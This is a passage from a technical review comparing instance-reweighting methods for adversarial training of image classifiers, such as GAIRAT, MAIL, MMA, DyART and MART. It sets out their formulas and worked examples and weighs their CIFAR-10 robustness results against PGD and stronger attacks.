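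To test this, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using a Euclidean limit on the perturbations. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary after PGD training, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an MMA network with a maximum radius of 32/255 had the following results against a large collection of PGD attacks, some of which used perturbations computed on other networks:

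| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD attacks, radius 8/255 | PGD attacks, radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

The advantage is mostly at the larger radius. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) reports that MMA did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

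*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) reduces an image's radius for the next epoch if PGD changes the prediction, and increases it if PGD fails. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy against 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.36% to 41.16%.

Fakorede and colleagues set the radius with a formula instead:

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha d_i}$$

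Here dᵢ is the true class's probability on the clean image minus the highest other probability, and α controls how strongly the radius varies with dᵢ. With α = 0.5 and a usual radius of 8/255, an easy image with dᵢ = 0.8 gets a radius of about 11.9/255, while a misclassified image with dᵢ = −0.4 gets about 6.5/255. Easy images therefore get a stronger attack, whereas GAIRAT gives them a smaller weight.

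Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. The method keeps the radius but stops PGD early, either as soon as the network misclassifies the image or a set number of steps later. Every resulting image counts equally in the loss. The researchers argue that full-strength PGD can push images of different classes into each other's regions, making the images too hard to fit.

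*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compared this method with standard training on a wide ResNet, using the best checkpoints. Stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy from 86.92% to 89.16% and barely changed accuracy against PGD-20 (51.96% to 51.24%). But it lowered accuracy against 40-step PGD with five random starts from 51.28% to 46.14%, so the PGD-20 result considerably overstated the method's robustness.

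Changing the perturbation also changes an image's pull on the update. In the earlier two-pixel PGD example, a radius of 0.3 gave a perturbed score of −0.1 and a pull of 0.52. A radius of 0.2 would leave the score at 0.2 and reduce the pull to 0.45. A loss weight could reduce the pull by the same amount, but the gradient would still be computed on a different perturbed image.

### Resampling and replacing the loss

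The trainer could draw an image twice as often instead of giving it a weight of 2. This keeps the average gradient the same but changes the individual steps. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, studied a simple loss with two minima, one for each of two groups. The group that should have counted for 60% of the loss made up only 10% of the sample, so its examples needed a weight of 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training began close to the better minimum but soon jumped to the worse one, because each rare example caused a very large step. Resampling stayed near the better minimum.

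Resampling an image in adversarial training also produces new adversarial examples, because PGD attacks the image each time the trainer draws it, from a new random start and with newer parameters. A weight on the loss only scales the gradient from one attack.

Replacing cross-entropy with another loss can be exactly equivalent to weighting it. If a loss depends only on p_y and rises as p_y falls, its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient times a positive number. PGD then takes the same steps as it does with cross-entropy, and the model update is the same as for cross-entropy weighted by that number, treated as a constant. Focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p_y, is one such loss. *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation* (2021) treats it as a way to give well-classified examples less weight.

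*Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) sets the size of each example's gradient directly instead of weighting the loss. It divides the cross-entropy gradient by 2(1 − p_y), the sum of its absolute entries, and multiplies the result by the chosen weight. Without this division, an example with p_y = 0.3 has a gradient 7 times as large as one with p_y = 0.9, so giving it 9 times the weight would make its gradient 63 times as large. With the division, its gradient is 9 times as large.

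The equivalence does not extend to losses that treat the wrong classes differently than cross-entropy does. The CW loss, for example, uses only the wrong class with the highest logit, so it changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size, and PGD may find a different perturbation.

### When weights stop mattering

Weights have a limited effect on a network that can fit all its training data. In ordinary training, researchers often use importance weights to correct for differences between the training data and the data the network will face later. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of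 the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training.

The cause is the shape of cross-entropy. Once a classifier separates the training data, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger. For an example with a large score u in favour of the correct class, the two-class loss is approximately e⁻ᵘ. A weight w changes this to

$$w\,e^{-u} = e^{-(u - \log w)}$$

so it has the same effect as subtracting log w from the score. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only about 5.5. That matters a great deal when scores are around 5, but very little when they are around 500.

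For linear classifiers, the decision boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the nearest training points as far from the boundary as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights cannot change this limit. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the same point three times, and extra copies do not change which points are nearest. As a remedy, they replace the exponential tail of the loss with a polynomial one such as 1/u. A weight then rescales the score instead of shifting it, so its effect does not disappear as the scores grow. With importance weights, their loss gave test accuracies up to 9% higher than cross-entropy.

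The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that on separable data, a linear classifier's distance from the maximum-margin direction has a bound proportional to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. The weights affect how fast the classifier approaches this direction, and larger weights for points near the boundary can speed it up.

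These results do not cover GAIRAT, whose weights change during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to changing weights, including those that grow with an example's loss. A linear classifier trained with logistic loss still approaches the maximum-margin solution if the training loss approaches zero, the classifier's direction settles and no weight shrinks to zero. The paper proves similar results for very wide networks, but these require squared error or a penalty on the parameters. With such a penalty, the weights matter only if the penalty is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data.

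Byrd and Lipton's experiments partly agree. A penalty on large parameters and batch normalisation each preserved some of the effect of weighting the loss, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing some images of one class had a lasting effect where weighting did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and also found that the effect of weighting faded.

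### Whether weights fade in adversarial training

The same thing should happen in adversarial training if the classifier can fit every perturbed input. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, showed that a linear classifier trained this way approaches a maximum-margin solution that takes the perturbations into account. They did not study weights, but the argument about repeated points still applies, because three copies of an image have the same allowed perturbations as one and so leave the limit unchanged.

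Deep networks are usually far from that limit. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and they rarely reached zero error on the perturbed training images. Larger networks reduced the error only slightly. At a radius of 16/255, even the error on clean training images stayed above zero.

Weights can permanently affect a network's predictions on examples it cannot fit. Xu and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that no linear boundary can separate. In the simplest case, two images of different classes have the same perturbed version. The loss is then lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 if the weights are equal, or probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 if the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, however long training continues.

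It is less clear whether CIFAR-10 contains such conflicts. Balaji and colleagues argue that the boxes around images of different classes overlap at a radius of 8/255, and show a bird whose box contains pictures that look like deer. But those pictures are not in the training set, so they do not prevent a network from fitting it. Errors that remain after 100 epochs may also just mean that the network needs more training or more parameters.

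Even if a network could eventually fit everything, the usual training methods would probably stop before the effect of the loss weights faded. Byrd and Lipton found that networks trained with different loss weights began to converge with one another only long after they had reached perfect training accuracy. Adversarial training rarely reaches that point, especially when researchers keep an early checkpoint to avoid robust overfitting. It also commonly uses batch normalisation and a penalty on large parameters.

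Some weights are so small that they almost remove an image from the loss. The example formula in GAIRAT's paper, with its adjustable offset at zero, gives the easiest images about 1/22,000 of the weight of the hardest.

GAIRAT's training runs suggest that its weights have a lasting effect. The runs began with a 30-epoch burn-in using equal weights, because a barely trained network gives little information about which images are hard. If weights mattered only early in training, this delay should have removed most of their influence. Yet the weighted networks ended with higher error on perturbed training images than standard training, and lower error on perturbed test images. At smaller radii, where networks come closer to fitting every perturbed training image, the effect of weights should fade sooner.

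## Weights based on distance to the decision boundary

GAIRAT gives most of the loss weight to images near the decision boundary. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image, so training should concentrate on the images that matter most for robustness. It claims that these are the images near the boundary, that the least-steps count κ identifies them, and that giving them more weight should push the boundary away from them. The argument depends on all four claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

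### Limited capacity

At a radius of 8 levels, the box around a CIFAR-10 image can contain 17³⁰⁷² different images, and a robust network must give all of them the same label. The GAIRAT paper argues that making the output smooth over such large regions uses up the network's capacity.

As evidence, the researchers plotted training error for networks that still misclassified some perturbed training images after 100 epochs. They also trained a ResNet-18 at perturbation radii from 1/255 to 16/255 and found that even a slightly larger radius clearly raised this error.

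But an error that remains after 100 epochs may only mean that training was too short or too unstable. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and it learned to classify almost 100% of the perturbed training images correctly. They then gave every image a random label, so the network could only memorise. TRADES still reached nearly 100% training accuracy. Standard adversarial training did not converge, but it did when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on perturbed images. They attribute the failure to unstable gradients, since the TRADES result shows that the network had enough capacity.

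These runs omitted the penalty on large parameters used in GAIRAT's experiments, though adding such measures to TRADES made little difference. A wide ResNet therefore seems to have enough capacity for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, namely that many networks fail to fit some perturbed images in a training run of ordinary length, and that the weights can influence which ones.

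### Why images near the boundary might matter more

The GAIRAT paper calls images near the boundary "attackable" and images far from it "guarded". It compares attackable images to the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points closest to it.

To show that attackable images lie near the boundary, the researchers took an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and computed κ for 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class. They compressed each image's ten logits into two dimensions and plotted pairs of classes. Images with a low κ generally lay where the two classes met. The plots support a link between κ and closeness to the boundary, at least as represented in the network's outputs, but they do not show that these images matter more for robustness.

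The paper bases this on how κ changes during training. In a standard run, the typical κ jumped when the learning rate first fell, at epoch 30, and then kept rising. This means more and more images became guarded, and the researchers argue that this majority outweighs the few attackable images and causes robust overfitting.

*Robust Alignment* describes a more direct test, with a result that counts against GAIRAT. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary images as those that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a radius of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbations of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly changed the network's robustness, while reducing the perturbations of the other images made it much less robust.

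The paper concludes that changing the weights of boundary images would not affect robustness much either, but the experiment changed only their perturbations. The paper also defines boundary images very narrowly, and such a small group may have little effect because of its size. GAIRAT gives high weights to many images that are further from the boundary.

Another experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) perturbed only a quarter of each batch and trained on clean versions of the rest. They chose the quarter at random, with a higher probability for images whose logit margin was close to zero. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.25% accuracy against PGD-40, compared with 30.23% when every image was equally likely to be chosen and 38.02% when every image was perturbed.

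The ten-point gap between the two ways of choosing suggests that images near the boundary are the most useful to perturb. However, 38% is very low for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, which usually reaches about 50% against PGD-20. The network with no adversarial training scored 11.55%, but such networks normally score close to zero, so the test attack may have been weak. Ye and colleagues give the highest priority to images with a margin near zero on either side of the boundary, whereas GAIRAT gives its largest weights to images the network already misclassifies.

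### The blocking effect

GAIRAT's paper argues against using the size of the loss to judge which images matter. Because of the blocking effect described earlier, important and unimportant images may end up with similar losses. Counting attack steps could still distinguish them.

The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* that, at larger radii, losses on the perturbed training images varied widely, with many small and many large. Any blocking effect therefore does not make the losses nearly equal.

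Yu and colleagues then trained networks at a radius of 8/255 without images in certain loss ranges. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out images with small losses, but not when they left out images with large losses. The comparison was slightly uneven because they removed small-loss images from the start but large-loss images only later, for example from epoch 100. Still, the size of the loss clearly identified images that affect robust overfitting. The result supports GAIRAT's approach of reducing the influence of easy images, but weakens its reason for measuring difficulty with κ instead of the loss.

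### How GAIRAT counts steps

GAIRAT computes κ during the PGD attack that it already runs for training, so the count costs almost nothing extra:

1. Set κ to 0 and start from the clean image.
2. If the network classifies the current image correctly, add 1 to κ.
3. Take one PGD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps, then return the last image and κ.

An image that the network misclassifies before the attack gets κ = 0, and one that it never misclassifies gets κ = K. Because the check comes before each step, an image that the network first misclassifies only after the last step also gets κ = K. The attack continues after it succeeds, so it returns the same image as ordinary PGD from the same starting point.

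The paper estimates the distance to the boundary as κ times the step size α. This works well for the two-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD. The score was 0.8, and changing both pixels by r could lower it by 3r, so the boundary was 0.8/3 ≈ 0.267 away. PGD needed three steps of 0.1, so the estimate is κα = 0.3.

For CIFAR-10, the estimate fails when κ is high. The main experiments used α = 0.007 and ε = 0.031, so five steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the box. An image with κ = 7 would have an estimated distance of 0.049, even though PGD found an adversarial example no more than 0.031 away. Above about five, κ reflects how long the search took, which may have little to do with distance.

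### From counts to weights

The paper leaves the best choice of weights as an open question and suggests this formula:

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so w lies between 0 and 1 and falls as κ grows. The offset λ controls how many images get a high weight. GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, a batch of four images might have these weights:

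| κ | Weight before normalising | Share of the batch's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.464 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

Standard adversarial training would give each image 25% of the weight. Here the two hardest images have 99% of it, and the safest has almost none. The image with κ = 7 also has little influence, even though PGD found an adversarial example for it.

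The formula is a sigmoid in disguise. With σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ),

$$\frac{1 + \tanh u}{2} = \sigma(2u)$$

so for K = 10 the weight is σ(10 + 2λ − 2κ). It equals one half at κ = 5 + λ and falls steeply on either side. With λ = 0, it drops from 0.88 at κ = 4 to 0.12 at κ = 6, which makes it close to a cut-off between images that count and images that do not. A λ of −1 moves the cut-off one step earlier, and a very large λ gives every image the same weight.

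The researchers compared this "tanh-type" formula with a "sigmoid-type" one, σ(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)), and with a straight line. The first two are the same curve with different slopes, so the comparison was in effect about how strongly to favour hard images. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the hardest images get about 22,000 times the weight of the easiest under the tanh formula, 148 times under the sigmoid and 11 times under the straight line. The tanh formula gave the best accuracy against PGD-20, and all three lost a similar amount of clean accuracy. Lowering λ also raised accuracy against PGD-20, but reduced clean accuracy further.

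An image that the network misclassifies even without an attack gets the largest weight, however far it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The paper mentions that such images could be outliers that are better discarded, but it includes no experiment that discards them.

GAIRAT applies these weights only after its burn-in period. A shorter burn-in gave higher accuracy against PGD-20 and slightly lower clean accuracy.

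### Results against PGD

The main experiment trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with λ = 0 and a burn-in of 60 epochs. The table gives medians over five runs.

| Method and checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-40, five random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT, best | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| Standard, last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
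| GAIRAT, last | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |

At the best checkpoints, GAIRAT's accuracy was 5.9 points higher than standard training's against PGD-20 and 1.2 points lower on clean images. Protection from robust overfitting cannot explain the gain, because standard training also used its best checkpoint. The researchers chose the checkpoints by their PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which may slightly inflate both methods' scores. Standard training peaked at epoch 60 or 61, while GAIRAT peaked at epoch 90 or 92, after a second cut in the learning rate.

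Adding the weights to friendly adversarial training gave 88.59% clean accuracy and 56.21% accuracy against PGD-20, both higher than for standard adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be inevitable.

However, the gain shrinks against stronger attacks. Against PGD with more steps and five starting points, GAIRAT's lead at the best checkpoints fell from 5.9 to 4.3 points. A weighted version of TRADES led ordinary TRADES by 6.9 points against PGD-20, but by 2.4 against the stronger attack. A real gain in robustness should not shrink this much when the attacker searches harder. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT does worse than standard training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines its weaknesses with attacks that rescale the logits.

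### Objections to counting steps

Wang and colleagues proposed weights based on the network's probabilities. They agree that images near the boundary should get more weight, but argue that κ is a poor way to find them. With ten attack steps, κ can take only 11 values, and it depends on the path the attack follows.

A single image illustrates the second problem. Ordinary PGD had made almost no progress on it after 14 steps and had still not fooled the network after 50, so the image had κ = 50 and looked safe. A version of PGD that carries some momentum from one step to the next and searches for the best step size succeeded after 14 or 15 steps (the paper gives both figures), even though the two attacks had followed very similar paths.

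Under GAIRAT's formula, such a mistake almost completely removes a vulnerable image from training. Wang and colleagues also found that a small share of the CIFAR-10 images with the maximum count, κ = 10, were vulnerable. Because the safe images in this group have the same κ, it can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

### Probabilistic margins

Their alternative is margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), which measures closeness by the gap between two probabilities. For an image x with true class y and a PGD perturbation δ, they define three probabilistic margins:

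$$\mathrm{PM}^{\text{nat}} = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}} = p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x+\delta)$$

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\text{dif}} = p_y(x) - p_y(x+\delta^{(\kappa)})$$

The natural margin uses the clean image and the adversarial margin uses the perturbed one. Each ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the network misclassifies that image. The difference margin is the drop in the true class's probability after κ attack steps. It is meant as a continuous counterpart of κ, but computing it still requires κ to select the perturbed image. It can also be misleading when the attack has little effect on an image, because the very small drop gives that image a small margin and so a large weight. Wang and colleagues mainly tested the natural and adversarial margins, and used the adversarial margin for their main results.

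These margins are called path-independent because two attacks that end at the same perturbed image give the same value. Attacks that end at different images can still give different values, so a weak attack can make the adversarial margin too high, just as it can make κ too high. The error does less harm when the attack nearly succeeds, because the margin is then close to zero and the image does not look completely safe.

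MAIL turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid:

$$w = \sigma\big(-\gamma\,(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)\big)$$

The weight is one half when the margin equals β, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For standard adversarial training, MAIL uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. With TRADES it uses γ = 2 and β = 0, and the weights multiply only the penalty on changes in the output. The weights start after a burn-in of 74 epochs and have an average of 1 in each batch. The following batch shows how different the two settings are:

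| Probability of true class under attack | Highest other probability | Margin | Share of weight, γ = 10, β = −0.5 | Share of weight, γ = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 | 0.879 | 0.391 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.119 | 0.315 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.219 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.000001 | 0.075 |

With the steeper setting, the third image has almost no influence, even though its perturbed version is barely on the correct side of the boundary. Images that the attack pushes well past the boundary get high weights. This is consistent with the aim of favouring clean images near the boundary, since an attack with a fixed radius can push those furthest across. A mislabelled image also gets a very large weight, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MAIL may be more sensitive to wrong labels than standard training.

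The next table gives their accuracies against 100-step PGD, averaged over five runs. The networks are ResNet-18s except in the wide ResNet column.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.91% | 49.43% | 54.76% | 28.69% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 58.74% | 64.67% | 25.74% |
| MAIL | 55.25% | 58.86% | 65.54% | 27.62% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 54.88% | 55.12% | 29.83% |
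| MAIL with TRADES | 53.68% | 57.40% | 58.40% | 30.28% |

GAIRAT and MAIL both performed much better than standard training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but worse on CIFAR-100. On the wide ResNet, MAIL had lower clean accuracy (84.83%) than GAIRAT (86.30%) and standard training (87.80%).

These CIFAR-10 results give little reason to prefer margins to step counts. MAIL beat GAIRAT by 0.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.1 on the wide ResNet. Another comparison in the same paper lists GAIRAT's accuracy on the ResNet-18 as 54.14% instead of 54.81%, and that 0.67-point difference is larger than MAIL's lead on either network.

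Making the weights continuous also doesn't seem to matter much against PGD. In an experiment with TRADES, Wang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a step function that gave every image a weight of either 0.2 or 0.8. Accuracy was 53.53%, compared with 53.68% for the sigmoid. Computing the margin from logits instead of probabilities gave 53.58%. The stronger evidence for MAIL's margins comes from attacks other than PGD.

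### Measuring the distance itself

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define an input's distance to the boundary as the size of the smallest change that moves the input onto it. Neither κ nor a probabilistic margin is a distance between images, and the paper notes that a larger logit margin does not always mean a larger distance.

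For example, the two-pixel classifier's score of 0.8 corresponds to a natural probabilistic margin of 0.38. If we multiply the classifier's coefficients by ten, the score becomes 8 and the margin rises to 0.999, but the boundary is still 0.267 away. PGD also still needs three steps, so κ stays the same. κ is coarse, but it has the advantage of not depending on how confident the network is.

Xu and colleagues used true distances to study how training moves the boundary, which bears on GAIRAT's claim that extra weight would move it usefully. They applied a single update of standard adversarial training to an ordinarily trained network and to a partly robust one. For every correctly classified image in the batch, they used FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to find the nearest point on the boundary, then calculated whether the update moved the boundary closer to the image or further away.

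The decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images within 8/255 of it in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update used those images. All the images in a batch share one set of parameters, so an update that helps most of them can harm the rest. These results give some support to the idea that equal weights do not protect the most vulnerable images well.

Their own method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), tries to increase the distances directly. Besides the clean cross-entropy, it minimises a cost for each image at distance R from the boundary:

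$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

α controls how strongly the method favours the nearest images, and r₀ is a cut-off distance. To save time, DyART estimates the distance with a smoothed version of the boundary. In the ordinarily trained network, most images were within 4/255 of the boundary. A standard update moved the boundary towards 29.2% of these images, while a DyART update moved it towards 15.3%.

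DyART's weighting is too weak to explain this improvement. The slope of h, which weights each image, has size e^(−αR). With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, it falls from 1 at the boundary to about 0.83 at the cut-off, a factor of about 1.2, compared with 22,000 for GAIRAT. DyART may do better mainly because it trains on points near the closest part of the boundary, while PGD searches for the highest loss anywhere in the box.

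Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, doubt that hard images need more training. They measured how far perturbations shifted the logits of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, random perturbations caused a larger shift for images that the network then misclassified than for those it still classified correctly. After standard adversarial training, PGD-20 caused a smaller shift for the images that fooled the network than for the others. They infer that the adversarially trained network has already learned to keep its output stable on hard images, and that the problem is a boundary that lies too close to them. On this view, giving these images extra weight would make the output even more stable without improving the boundary's position.

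But the shift may be smaller simply because images that PGD can fool often have small logit margins before the attack, so a small shift is enough to change the label. An image with a large margin can shift much more and still be classified correctly. The measurement therefore does not show that the network has learned the hard images better.

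## Weights based on the model's confidence and uncertainty

MAIL calculates its weights from the probabilities the network gives to the true class and the most likely wrong class. Other methods also calculate weights from the softmax output, but by different criteria. Focal weighting and local reweighting favour images whose true class has a low probability after the attack, while MART uses the probability before the attack. Entropy weighting favours images on which the network is undecided, so confident mistakes get little weight.

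### Focal weighting

Focal weighting multiplies the cross-entropy on a perturbed image by a power of the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes:

$$(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\big(-\log p_y\big)$$

Setting γ to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy, which already pulls on the true class's logit with a strength of 1 − p_y. If the trainer treats the weight as a constant, the combined pull is (1 − p_y)^(γ+1). Focal weighting thus sharpens a preference that the loss already has:

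| Probability of true class under attack | Pull, γ = 0 | Pull, γ = 1 | Pull, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.343 |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Focal weighting mostly reduces the influence of easy images and does little to distinguish among hard ones. With γ = 2, an image with a true-class probability of 0.30 has 343 times as much influence as one at 0.90, compared with 7 times under plain cross-entropy. But an image at 0.001 has only 37% more influence than one at 0.10.

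This weighting needs a burn-in period less than GAIRAT does, because an untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so all the weights start out nearly equal. The average weight falls later in training because the formula doesn't fix the total. If the true class typically has a probability of 0.9 under attack, γ = 1 reduces the loss to about a tenth of its unweighted value, and the training steps shrink too unless the trainer normalises the weights.

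### MART and misclassified images

Adversarial training perturbs even the images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues asked whether these images should be treated differently in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020).

They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. It classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They collected the 13% it got wrong and an equally large set it got right. They then retrained the network several times, changing how they treated one of these sets while handling all other images as usual, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20.

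| Change to the treatment | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Large drop in robust accuracy | Slight drop |
| FGSM instead of PGD | Almost no effect | Some loss |
| Extra penalty on changes in the output | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

The strength of the attack probably matters little for misclassified images because the network gets them wrong even without one. Leaving them unperturbed does more damage. MMA also trains on clean versions of misclassified images, but it starts perturbing an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly. This experiment never perturbed the chosen set, so its result does not necessarily count against MMA. In the same paper's comparison, MMA scored 48.33% against PGD-20, slightly above standard training's 47.55%.

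The result also fits the experiment in *Robust Alignment*, where weaker perturbations of images just inside the boundary barely affected robustness. That experiment left out images that the network already misclassified, and these may be the hard images that matter most.

The third change led to misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). Write h(x) for the predicted class and x̂ for the perturbed image. Every image incurs a cost of 1 if the network misclassifies x̂. A misclassified image incurs another cost of 1 if the attack changes its predicted class:

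$$\mathbf{1}[h(\hat{x}) \neq y] \;+\; \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq h(\hat{x})]\cdot\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y]$$

The symbol **1** is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correctly classified image doesn't need the second cost, because any change in its predicted class is already an error. Like any count of errors, these costs have no useful gradient, so MART replaces each of the three with a smooth quantity:

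$$-\log p_y(\hat{x}) \;-\; \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first two terms, which the paper calls boosted cross-entropy, replace the first loss. The divergence, which TRADES also uses, replaces the second, and the weight 1 − p_y(x) replaces the test for misclassification. PGD still maximises ordinary cross-entropy.

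MART's weight multiplies only the divergence penalty. An image that the network correctly classifies with 99% confidence loses almost all of that penalty but keeps its full adversarial cross-entropy, so MART never removes an image from training, whereas GAIRAT can come close to doing so.

Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with the first class correct, and the attack swaps the first two probabilities. The boosted cross-entropy is 1.41 + 1.09 = 2.50 and the divergence is 0.42. With λ = 6, the penalty would be 2.52 without the weight. The weight of 0.33 reduces it to 0.84.

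When the network misclassifies a clean image, MART's penalty, like that of TRADES, pulls the output on the perturbed image towards the same mistake. But the clean prediction is usually less wrong than the perturbed one. If the true class has a probability of 0.20 on the clean image and 0.05 under attack, the penalty pulls the 0.05 up towards 0.20. Wang, Zou and colleagues argue that when the network cannot classify even the clean image, a correct answer under attack may be too hard to achieve, so a stable output is a more realistic goal.

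MART also lets the gradient flow through its weight. Raising p_y(x) lowers the weight and so reduces the penalty, which pushes the network to become more confident in the true class on clean images. The loss has no cross-entropy term on clean images, and this weight is the only part of it that depends on both the label and the clean output.

### How much of MART's gain comes from the weight

The boosted cross-entropy itself differs from the standard training loss. Its second term doubles the gradient that lowers the logit of the strongest wrong class k, from p_k to 2p_k. With only two classes, the two terms are identical and the loss is twice the cross-entropy.

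Wang, Zou and colleagues tested the parts of MART's loss by removing or replacing them one at a time when training a ResNet-18. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout training, so a substantial part of MART's advantage does not come from weighting. Removing the weight but keeping the divergence also lowered robust accuracy considerably. The weight helped from the start, while the divergence mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80.

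Removing the weight is a flawed test of its effect, because the penalty then applies at full strength to every image, which makes the total penalty larger as well as more even. If the average weight were 0.4, the penalty would become 2.5 times as strong. A fairer comparison would give every image the average weight. MART did better than TRADES throughout tests with λ from 0.5 to 50, but TRADES also lacks the boosted cross-entropy, so the weight may not explain the difference.

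Another test applied the weighted penalty to 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, chosen at random, and robust accuracy rose steadily as the share increased. The paper presents this as support for treating misclassified images differently. The result shows that the penalty helps, but because the images were chosen at random, it gives little evidence about which ones need it.

The main results on CIFAR-10 used a wide ResNet:

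| Method | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

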